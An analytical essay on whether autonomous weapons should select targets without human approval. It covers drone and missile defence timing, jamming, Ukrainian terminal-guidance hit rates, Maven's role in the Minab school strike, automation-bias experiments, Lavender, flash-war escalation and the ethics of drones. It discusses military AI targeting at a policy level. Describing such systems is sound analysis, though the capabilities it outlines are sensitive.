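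Earlier detection can let an operator approve each target without reducing the number of drones the gun stops. If the gun can hit drones out to 800 metres and the sensors detect them at 2,400, the operator can approve six before the first comes within range. The operator stays ahead of the gun from then on, so the gun stops eight drones, the same number as it would without approval.

Approving targets as a group works only if one judgement applies to all of them. In a British trial, two of eight quadcopters scouted ahead while the others tracked targets standing in for an armoured column. An operator then gave permission and the swarm carried out a simulated bombing, according to a Ukrainian account of a report in *The Telegraph*. A person can reasonably judge a column of tanks, or ten fast objects over an empty field, as one target, but ten vehicles on a road that civilians also use may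 each need a separate judgement.

Where even group approval is too slow, defenders can put a human on the loop, who probably couldn't prevent the first mistaken shot but could prevent the next ones. Reaction time is therefore a good reason to stop requiring approval before every shot in some kinds of defence, but not to remove the human's ability to intervene.

### Defensive guns and attacks on people

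Navies accepted automatic fire decades ago as a defence against missiles. The US Navy's Phalanx, for example, is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that warships carry as a last defence. In automatic mode it finds, tracks and fires at incoming objects while the crew supervises. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, crosses the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so a crew that had to approve each shot could lose the ship.

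In July 2026 the Marine Corps chose a newer gun, the Bullfrog, made by Allen Control Systems. It is an M240 machine gun on a motorised mount. Breaking Defense reports that it can fire 850 rounds a minute and will join an air-defence system carried on two small all-terrain vehicles. UNITED24 Media gives its effective range as up to 800 metres. A drone flying at 30 metres a second takes about 27 seconds to cover that distance, so a marine would probably have time to approve an attack on a single drone. Whether the gun needs to fire automatically depends mainly on how many drones arrive together.

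Cost is another reason for buying the Bullfrog, and it would apply even if a marine ordered every burst. Military Times (2026) reports that American forces fighting Iran have used interceptors costing around $4 million against Shahed drones that can cost about $35,000. The Bullfrog's maker claims a cost per kill as low as $10.

The Bullfrog detects and tracks targets and aims automatically, but Military Times does not say who orders it to fire. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites it as a weapon already in the field that meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon. If a marine has to approve each attack, automatic aiming is not enough to meet that definition.

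The JURIST commentary also lists the standards that scholars have proposed for human intervention. The weakest require only that people be able to cancel or suspend an attack. Others require that people have "sufficient time" to intervene or deliberate, and the strictest require direct human control at all times. Its author, the lawyer Elliot Winter, considers direct control the safest option. Taken literally, that standard would rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode, so a treaty that adopted it would need an exception for shooting down incoming weapons.

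Such an exception is easier to justify than a general permission for autonomous weapons. The attacker decides how much time the defenders have, and waiting may get people killed. An incoming missile isn't a civilian and cannot surrender. The crew also knows roughly what should be in the surrounding air or water, although a friendly aircraft could still stray into the area.

Attacks on people differ from the defence of a ship because the attacker usually chooses when to strike. A soldier on a motorcycle may disappear behind trees during an eight-second confirmation, which is a real military disadvantage. In most cases, though, the attacker loses an opportunity, whereas a ship's crew that waits too long may die. The exception is when an enemy soldier is about to fire, but a sensor would then have to distinguish that soldier from one who is surrendering, and the ICRC thinks sensors may be unable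 to do this.

The need for fast reactions does not justify letting a machine select targets at a fixed site. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was such a site, so the Russian operators could have studied pictures of it for a week and marked the exact tank they wanted to hit. If they left the choice to software, it was for some other reason, such as the lack of a radio link or the wish to save work.

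### Jamming

An operator may have plenty of time to decide but be unable to send the decision to the drone. Jammers drown out its radio link with noise, and hills and buildings can also block the signal. Advocates often treat this loss of contact as part of the argument from speed. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026), for instance, said that AI takes over when the operator is too far away or cannot react within fractions of a second. These problems need different solutions, because even a perfect radio link would not help an operator who has only two seconds to decide.

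Jamming is a serious problem for small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. In early 2025 it reportedly brought down at least half of them before they reached their targets, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of a *Forbes* report (2025). The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces has acknowledged that Ukrainian forces often jam their own drones too.

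In many cases the operator can choose the target before the jamming starts. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 30 metres a second crosses 300 metres in ten seconds. Ukrainian software can recognise and lock on to targets from an average distance of 1 km in combat, so the pilot can mark the target while the link still works and let the software fly the drone the rest of the way.

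Horowitz and colleagues describe the same sequence for the TFL-1, a widely used Ukrainian guidance module. Video from a Ukrainian drone, intercepted by Russians and reported in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, shows the drone locking on, losing its signal and continuing to the target.

Jamming that covers a wide area is harder to deal with, because the drone may lose contact before anyone has seen a target. One Ukrainian system, the VGI-9, has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot can take over again. Both armies have also flown drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect. These drones still miss as much as 80% of the time, according to reports cited by Army Technology.

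The jamming argument is strongest when a drone has to find a moving target far beyond its operator's reach, because none of this helps there. Suppose the army wants to hit supply lorries on a road 150 km behind the front, and no link survives that far. Nobody can mark a lorry in advance because nobody knows where it will be. The army must let the software choose, send something else or leave the lorries alone.

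This situation is becoming more common. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that AI targeting spread to Ukraine's medium-range drones in 2026 and that these drones began relentlessly hitting Russian convoys that spring, up to about 150 miles from the front. Axe describes terminal guidance, though, so people may still have chosen the targets.

The same distance makes errors harder to catch. An expert who spoke to UNN gave the example of a drone that flies 200 km alone, has a system error on the way and then threatens civilians or friendly troops. He expects operators to still be needed in the medium term, at least to guide the drone to the right area before it starts searching.

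Jamming is a poor reason to let a machine select the target when attacking a fixed site, because a person can choose the exact object before launch. The lack of a radio link explains why the Zaporizhzhia drones needed software to navigate and steer, but not why the software needed a list of possible targets.

### What has terminal guidance done for hit rates?

Supporters of autonomy often cite Ukrainian hit rates. CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It called this a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting rate of 20%, but the improvement from 10% would be at least sevenfold.

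These figures are estimates from soldiers and companies, some of which sell the software, not measurements from a controlled trial. CSIS says that several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the figures, which makes them more credible, but people in the same industry may repeat each other's numbers. The drones also only have to hit within a "reasonable radius", so one that damages a tank's tracks may count as a success even if the tank survives.

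The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. Highly skilled operators told CSIS that they succeed 30–50% of the time without the software. For them, a success rate of 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. A Ukrainian drone commander known as Michael told *Forbes* that his unit's few tests had been inconclusive, that the target had to stand out clearly from its background, and that a skilled pilot with good equipment could also reach 80%. The software had trouble following soldiers in woodland, and summer vegetation made targets harder to acquire.

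Michael's tests are nearly two years old, and the technology has improved since then. In November 2025, a pilot in the Kharkiv region said he had hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away and that this would have been impossible without the guidance software, according to The Gaze, citing Reuters.

The newest official figures are from September 2026, when Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. The ministry doesn't give the number of strikes or attempts, so the increase doesn't show whether accuracy improved. Flying ten times as many AI-guided drones at the same hit rate would also produce a tenfold increase.

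The same announcement describes a trial with clearer rules. Seven manufacturers each had to fly a drone 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Each manufacturer had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed.

This is better evidence than an interview, because every company faced the same task. But with only three attempts, a system that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The ministry mentions no jamming or decoys, so the result may be a poor guide to performance at the front.

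All these figures concern terminal guidance to targets that people had chosen. They are good evidence for automating the last stretch of flight, but they don't show whether software would choose targets well, or whether an army would hit more of the right targets if it removed human approval.

### Too few operators

The third argument is that Ukraine, which has fewer soldiers than Russia, cannot keep adding a trained crew for every few drones as the number of drones grows. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine's monthly drone use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025. The 2024 figure is probably too low, since CSIS puts Ukrainian production that year at nearly two million, but other counts confirm the growth. Horowitz and colleagues report that Ukraine made an estimated four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025 and was on course to make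 five to six million in 2026.

The crew spends most of its time preparing and flying the drone. Flying a first-person-view drone by hand takes long practice, and the pilot may also face a signal delay of two to three seconds, in which a lorry at 60 km/h moves between 33 and 50 metres. Terminal guidance removes much of this difficulty. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the automatic functions in between 30 minutes and a day.

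If software did all the flying and a person only approved the targets, one person could in theory approve targets for about 40 drones during a single flight, assuming each flight took five and a half minutes and each approval eight seconds. Operators would tire, and requests would sometimes arrive together, but an army could still reduce its crews a great deal before human approval limited how many drones it could fly.

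The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company that makes the TFL-1, is moving towards this arrangement. Its founder described to CSIS a series of steps in which software takes over the final approach, then bombing, target recognition, navigation without satellites, and finally take-off and landing. After the last step, a pilot would launch the drone and mark a point on the map. Whether a person would also approve the particular target is a separate design choice that the shortage of pilots does not determine.

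The shortage of people is a reason to drop human approval only if an army launches so many drones that it lacks the people even to look at the targets. Large swarms could create that situation, but in March 2025 CSIS found only small-scale experiments with swarms in Ukraine. An army could avoid the problem by launching fewer drones at once.

### Would a force that keeps approval lose?

Advocates reply that even if the delay for human approval rarely matters today, it will matter when the enemy stops requiring approval. For example, two armies with equal numbers of drones might be hunting each other's launch vehicles, but only one requires approval for every attack. If both find their targets at the same moment, the army that doesn't need approval strikes first, and some of the other army's drones never take off. An army that waits for this to happen before developing its own autonomous weapons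 may have no time to catch up.

Evidence suggests that such a race has begun. Russia has used the V2U since early 2025, and the Zaporizhzhia wreckage suggests that Russia now lets cheaper drones choose targets too. In 2023 Russia told the UN that it was not overly concerned about keeping total direct human control, according to Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* (2024). Ukraine has tested machine target selection in Crimea. A NATO-backed Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it inside an area that a person had drawn on a map, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

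Most of these weapons are still exceptions, which is evidence against a race. An AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said that current systems have "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and terminal guidance. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) reported in June that pilots still flew Ukrainian drones manually to the target area, and judged full autonomy technically possible but hardly desirable militarily. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that relevant weapons must remain under human control, according to Outlook India. China risks little by saying this and nobody can verify it, but the statement is still a poor basis for claiming that China has already decided to remove people.

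The war in Ukraine so far does not support the claim that an army will lose if it requires human approval for strikes. Russia has apparently gone further than Ukraine in letting drones choose targets, yet Ukraine regained ground in 2026 while officially keeping the decision to strike with people. This is the closest thing to a real test of the claim, but it is weak evidence, because Russia seems to have used such drones in small numbers and many other things affected the fighting.

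An army also does not always have to copy its enemy, contrary to what the reply assumes. Removing human approval of targets does not make an enemy drone fly faster. Defenders need to detect the drone sooner and shoot it down, and they can automate both tasks without letting their own drones choose which people to attack. Copying the enemy makes more sense in the duel between launch vehicles, where striking first protects an army's own force. Even there, the benefit depends on whether approval takes up a large share of the time between finding the target and hitting it.

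Some officials want the option of removing human approval without using it yet, as Al Carns has proposed for Britain. This would address the worry about having to catch up, and the Altius, whose operators still approve each attack, shows that it is feasible. But rivals cannot see which setting the software is in, so they may assume that approval will disappear on the first day of a war and prepare to remove it from their own weapons. Both armies could then end up without approval even if neither had found that removing it helped.

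## What do faster decisions do to judgement and to the risk of escalation?

American forces have greatly sped up their targeting without removing people from it. They use the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, and users can compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. Human analysts still have to check the software's labels, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven's record therefore helps to show how much people can contribute when the software works far faster than they do.

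### A thousand decisions an hour

A widely repeated goal for Maven is 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, reported that army leaders hoped firing units would reach this rate. She described a decision as "choosing and dismissing targets", so dismissing a target also counts, and 1,000 decisions could lead to far fewer than 1,000 strikes.

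As other writers repeated the figure, Army leaders' hope about decisions became a claim about what the software could already do. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* still presented the figure as an "ultimate goal". By the time of the Iran war, Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* stated that Maven could nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes every hour.

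Many people would also share the work, so each person would have more than 3.6 seconds per target. Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to examine every target, each would have 36 seconds. That may be enough for a column of tanks in open desert, but it is very little for a building in a town.

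Probasco's comparison comes from exercises in which soldiers fired at practice targets. It shows that Maven saves labour, but it provides little evidence of how many mistakes a small cell would make with real civilians present.

Supporters argue that faster software improves judgement. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Suppose a target takes 100 minutes, and software cuts the gathering from 97 minutes to seven. The analyst could then study that target for 93 minutes instead of three, or keep to three minutes and get through ten targets in the same 100 minutes. Whether judgement improves therefore depends on how many targets commanders ask for.

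CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. CSIS also says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates. One strike from that first day has since become the main test of this claim.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175 and Iranian state media reported 182. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but two American officials told The Intercept in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found American forces carried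 out the attack.

Commercial satellite images provide the strongest evidence about the cause. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017, walls and entrances apparently separated it from the base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American targeting data still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

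The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, though "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had made a similar legal criticism, that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

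The Pentagon's own findings are harder to assess because it has not published them. Officials who took part in the investigation described it to reporters without giving their names. According to the Los Angeles Times, they said that:

- an American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database (Bloomberg had reported this in June);
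- staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours;
- some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information;
- the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

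These officials were in a position to know, and their account of the old imagery matches the public satellite pictures. Outsiders cannot check what they said about Maven until the Pentagon releases the report. Central Command received the investigator's findings in April, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since.

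The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The allegation has not been proven, but if it is true, commanders knew the data might be wrong and accepted the risk, which would be worse than trusting the software too much.

People also disagree about how much AI had to do with it. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was more likely. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These statements are compatible with the investigators' later account, in which people had entered the wrong classification years earlier and Maven showed it to users, some of whom assumed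 that the software would have warned them. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies.

The need to react quickly to an enemy can't explain this strike, because the school could not move and the United States chose when the war began. Planners were short of time because the administration wanted an overwhelming attack before Iran could respond. Leaving one doubtful site for the second day would have made very little difference to the attack. There were also people there to catch the error, since the site passed through a review process that traditionally includes analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

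### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the software gave no warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. If the officials' account of Minab is right, the users' reliance on Maven was an error of omission.

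The standard military example of an error of commission comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system whose computer classifies approaching objects. Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two allied jets, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. A crew was present both times but did not prevent the mistake. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the two accidents partly to the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to established practice, which favoured the automatic settings.

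People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call such distrust algorithm aversion. Like the Patriot crew, who believed a computer that was wrong, the Vincennes crew thought they had very little time.

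Accidents like these are rare and complicated, so researchers have tried to measure automation bias in experiments. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and American allies such as Britain and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

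In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% probability of switching their answer after its advice, compared with 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. Participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25% of the time after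 AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

These figures measure reliance, which is not always a mistake. On average, participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give about 50%. Someone who does little better than guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested source. Participants also relied on people, and switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often soldiers would follow its wrong advice.

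Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They report two sets of switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in one place, and 6.5% and 11.6% in another. In both sets, the cadets switched about 60% as often as the civilians. The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested, switching 8.5% of the time for well-tested advisers and 4.6% for the others. The researchers also counted errors directly, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI contradicted their first answer in these rounds, the civilians followed wrong advice in 9% of cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

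They think military education may be the reason but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their minds. The cadets were students answering a 12-minute survey, not officers at war. If training does help, users of Maven may need a lot of it. Soldiers who operate the system are due to take an eight-hour course, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army).

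*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure affects pathologists who use AI to help with diagnosis. They relied on the software more when they worked against a countdown, and their performance fell by more than the shortage of time alone would explain. But they were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the software was right or wrong, and automation bias was not their main problem.

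In all these experiments, people formed their own view before they saw the advice. Maven's users often see the software's label first and have no earlier judgement to defend, so the experiments may underestimate how readily they would accept it. More reliable software could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. After 500 correct recommendations in a row, a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

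### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. This check could catch very few errors, because nearly all the people wrongly marked would also be men.

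The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting and judge the claim that checks lasted only seconds "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They say this in a footnote and do not examine the evidence in detail, so the length of the checks is still in dispute.

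In their explanation, the important human decision comes earlier. Suppose software gives each person a score, and a commander lowers the score needed for an attack from 90 to 80. That single judgement applies to thousands of people. The list of targets grows, and so does the share of people on it who are not militants. Reviewers may then follow every rule and still approve many wrongful attacks.

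### If approval is a formality, what should change?

Critics and advocates of autonomous weapons can agree that a hurried human reviewer adds little. Critics want armies to slow down until the review is meaningful. Advocates argue that if reviewers hardly ever change the outcome, an army can gain speed and lose little by removing them.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A hurried reviewer catches five, so 45 wrongful attacks still go ahead, and the advocates are right that this difference is small. But a reviewer with enough time and fresh information might catch 35 and leave only 15. The advocates' conclusion follows only if armies cannot provide such a review, and often they can. Twenty people dividing up the 1,000 targets could spend five minutes on each and finish in a little over four hours. That would be far too slow during a missile attack on a ship,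 but it is a short delay when planning the opening of a war.

Even a weak human reviewer can limit repeated mistakes. If the software misidentifies a type of tractor as a rocket launcher, it will do so every time. A person who sees the first wrecked tractor can stop the attacks, which will otherwise continue until the software runs out of targets or weapons.

The advocates have a better argument, which is that an empty check gives false assurance. Analysts may take less care because a lawyer will look at the target later, while the lawyer assumes that the analysts have checked the imagery. At Minab, some staff apparently expected the software to do it. An army that admitted nobody was reviewing targets might test its software more carefully. This is a good reason not to count a two-second glance as human control, but it doesn't justify abandoning the review, because the army could make the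 review work instead.

More time helps most when reviewers have to use it for an independent check, such as judging a new image before they see the software's label. Slowing down is not enough by itself. An analyst who spent an hour on the Minab entry in Maven would have seen the same wrong classification the whole time. To catch the error, the analyst needed a recent image or the note from 2019, and a reason to look for them. Even a civilian-harm specialist might not have raised questions about the site.

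Armies can test whether their approval process is a formality. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. A headquarters could likewise put known errors into its list of proposed targets during exercises and count how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers missed nearly all the errors, commanders would have to allow more time, provide better information or accept fewer targets. Running the same test on the software alone would show how many more errors would get through without a reviewer.

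The answer also depends on the target. A ship's crew under missile attack has no time for a second opinion. The critics' case for slowing down is strongest for fixed sites in towns, where an error may kill many civilians and an hour's delay rarely matters.

### Flash war

Faster decisions also create a danger when the automatic systems of two opponents react to each other. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, calls this a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018).

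He takes the name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive down American share prices. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point that day and recovered most of the loss within minutes. No trader had planned the crash; trading programs sold because prices were falling, and their sales pushed prices down further. An automatic five-second pause in trading on one futures market helped end the fall, and exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades.

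A flash war might begin with armed drones from two rival states patrolling the same disputed waters. One drone mistakes a flare for an attack and fires. The other side's drones return fire, as programmed, and alert others nearby, which join in. Each response triggers the next. By the time a commander has understood the first report, both sides have suffered losses that their leaders may feel obliged to avenge. Scharre worries most that nobody could pause the fighting, as a stock exchange can pause trading, or cancel the strikes afterwards.

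The comparison with share trading exaggerates the speed of a battle. Programs can trade thousands of times a second, whereas a missile flying at 300 metres a second takes 33 seconds to cover 10 km. A commander might need two minutes to understand what is happening, which is enough time for only three such strikes, one after another. Weapons also run out, but many drones can fire at once, and at a range of 1 km each strike would take only about three seconds.

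Horowitz's article "When Speed Kills" (2019) argues that leaders may escalate a crisis because they expect machines to fight quickly, even if no machine has made a mistake. Leaders who believe they could lose within minutes have a reason to strike first, or to hand control to their machines before the enemy does. The pressure is greater because rivals cannot see each other's software settings. This also makes arms control difficult, since inspectors can count aircraft more easily than they can check code.

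The war in Ukraine is a poor test of either argument. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when they began using these drones, so a mistaken attack could not start the war, and both armies expect to come under fire every day. The danger is greatest between states that are not at war and hope to avoid it.

RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, explored such a crisis in a wargame. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future where autonomous weapons were common. They could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some changed these settings to show resolve, much as a government might put its troops on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also suggested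 that crewed forces might deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones.

The game shows how such an escalation could happen but not how likely it is, because it was a single game and players had to imagine how future weapons would behave. Players also escalate in wargames without autonomous weapons, and there was no matching game with human-controlled forces, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from autonomy and how much from the crisis. Perhaps the most useful result is that players treated autonomy as a signal, because this gives governments a reason to loosen control just when a mistake would be most dangerous.

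### Can limits contain it?

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that armies can limit where each weapon operates, for how long and which targets it may attack, rather than giving it general permission to fight. The ICRC and others recommend such limits to protect civilians. The same limits would restrict escalation, though each would still leave some risk of it.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
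|---|---|---|
| Area | A drone cannot pursue an opponent beyond a set boundary | The two sides may disagree about where the boundary lies, or may both patrol the disputed zone |
| Time | A drone stops attacking after, say, 30 minutes | A fast exchange may be over much sooner |
| Target type | A gun that fires only at incoming missiles does not strike back at the launcher | The software may mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot did |
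| Number of shots | A drone must wait for a person after its first attack | One attack may be enough to start a crisis, and many drones may each make one |

Limiting the targets that weapons can attack without human approval probably does the most to prevent a flash war, which requires both sides' machines to keep responding to each other. If one side lets its weapons shoot down incoming missiles automatically but requires a person to approve any attack on the ships or bases that launched them, the automatic exchange ends there. It can do this without a treaty or the enemy's cooperation. It may lose some weapons while a commander considers the reply, but it gains time to find out whether the first shot was a mistake.

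These limits cannot control how people react. If a drone sinks a patrol boat and kills its crew, the victims' government may retaliate even though the drone stayed inside its area and attacked only once. The enemy also cannot see the limits and may assume there are none. Governments could reduce this risk by announcing some of their rules in advance and keeping a direct line open for reporting accidents, although a rival might not believe them.

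The limits also have to hold during a crisis. An officer may be able to widen a drone's search area or remove its limit on shots with a software update, and the players in RAND's game changed their settings during the confrontation. A government that relies on limits would therefore need to decide beforehand who may relax them, and require senior approval so that a frightened local commander could not do it alone.

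## Does autonomy protect a state's own soldiers, and must a state therefore use it?

In 2010 the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in "Moral Predators" that armed forces often have a duty to use drones. He based this on the principle of unnecessary risk, under which it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that achieves no greater good. Suppose a commander could clear a mined road with a remotely controlled machine but sends a soldier with a metal detector instead. Unless the commander has a reason, such as that the machine misses some mines, the order wrongs the soldier even if nothing explodes.

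Strawser applies the same reasoning to aircraft, concluding that the military must use a drone in a just action if it can replace a crewed aircraft without a significant loss of capability. He sees drones as one more step in a long history of moving soldiers further from their enemies, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014).

The duty applies only if the action is just, because the principle covers only orders that serve a good goal. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) pointed out that the obligation to remove soldiers from danger is less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective. A government waging a war of aggression can best protect its soldiers by bringing them home. "Capability" also includes the ability to fight lawfully. If flying by remote control made a crew any worse at sparing civilians, Strawser thinks the military should not use the drone. The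 principle also holds only when other things are equal, so a strong enough objection can override it.

### From drones to autonomous weapons

Strawser does not extend the duty to autonomous weapons. He thinks the objections to them are strong enough to override the principle. He told UConn Today, in *Zeroing in on Drones*, "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

The philosopher Erich Riesen argues in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) that anyone who accepts Strawser's argument for drones should extend it to autonomous weapons. An advocate of this step has to show that removing the operator's decision makes soldiers safer than remote control already does, that the weapon would obey the law of war at least as well, and that no other objection outweighs the gain.

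Riesen sees that physical safety is a problem for his argument, since operators bombing the enemy from a bunker in Nevada already seem about as safe as they could be. He therefore widens the principle to cover psychological risk and "moral risk", the chance of becoming blameworthy for a wrongful death. He argues that autonomous weapons would shift blame from young soldiers to commanders, companies and governments, and that it is better for many people to share blame than for one person to carry it all. But his own example, a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders voting on a drone strike, weakens the case for autonomy because it would spread the blame while leaving the decision to people.

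Riesen requires an autonomous weapon to comply with the law as well as weapons with a human in the loop do on average. He doesn't claim that such a weapon exists. A weapon could meet this standard and still have a serious weakness. Software might do better than people against tanks in open country and worse against gunmen in a town, and perform equally well overall. A commander attacking the town would need to know how it performs there.

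### Who would be safer?

The amount of physical protection depends on what autonomy replaces.

| Change | Who leaves danger | Must software choose the target? |
|---|---|---|
| From a crewed aircraft to a Reaper | The aircrew | No |
| From a Reaper to an autonomous version | Almost nobody | Yes |
| From a drone pilot near the front to one far behind it | The pilot, but not the people who launch the drone | No, if the data link reaches that far |
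| From a drone pilot near the front to an autonomous drone | The pilot, but not the people who launch the drone | Yes |
| From soldiers carrying supplies to a ground robot | The soldiers who would have made the trip | No |
| From soldiers attacking inside a tunnel to an armed robot | The soldiers who would have gone in | Only if no link or cable works underground |

Much of the protection that drones give pilots comes from remote control. In March and April 2025, the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven Reapers, which are large American drones, in under six weeks. No pilot died, because none was on board. If the Reapers had chosen their own targets, the Americans would have lost the same aircraft and saved no additional pilots.

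Some teams work closer to the fighting, launching and recovering drones at airfields in the region, but van der Linden (2016) noted in *Arguments against Drone Warfare* that they run few risks because they can work hundreds of miles from the strike. Automatic take-off and landing could bring some of the pilots on these teams home, and a person could still approve every attack. The mechanics and the people who load the missiles would have to stay in either case.

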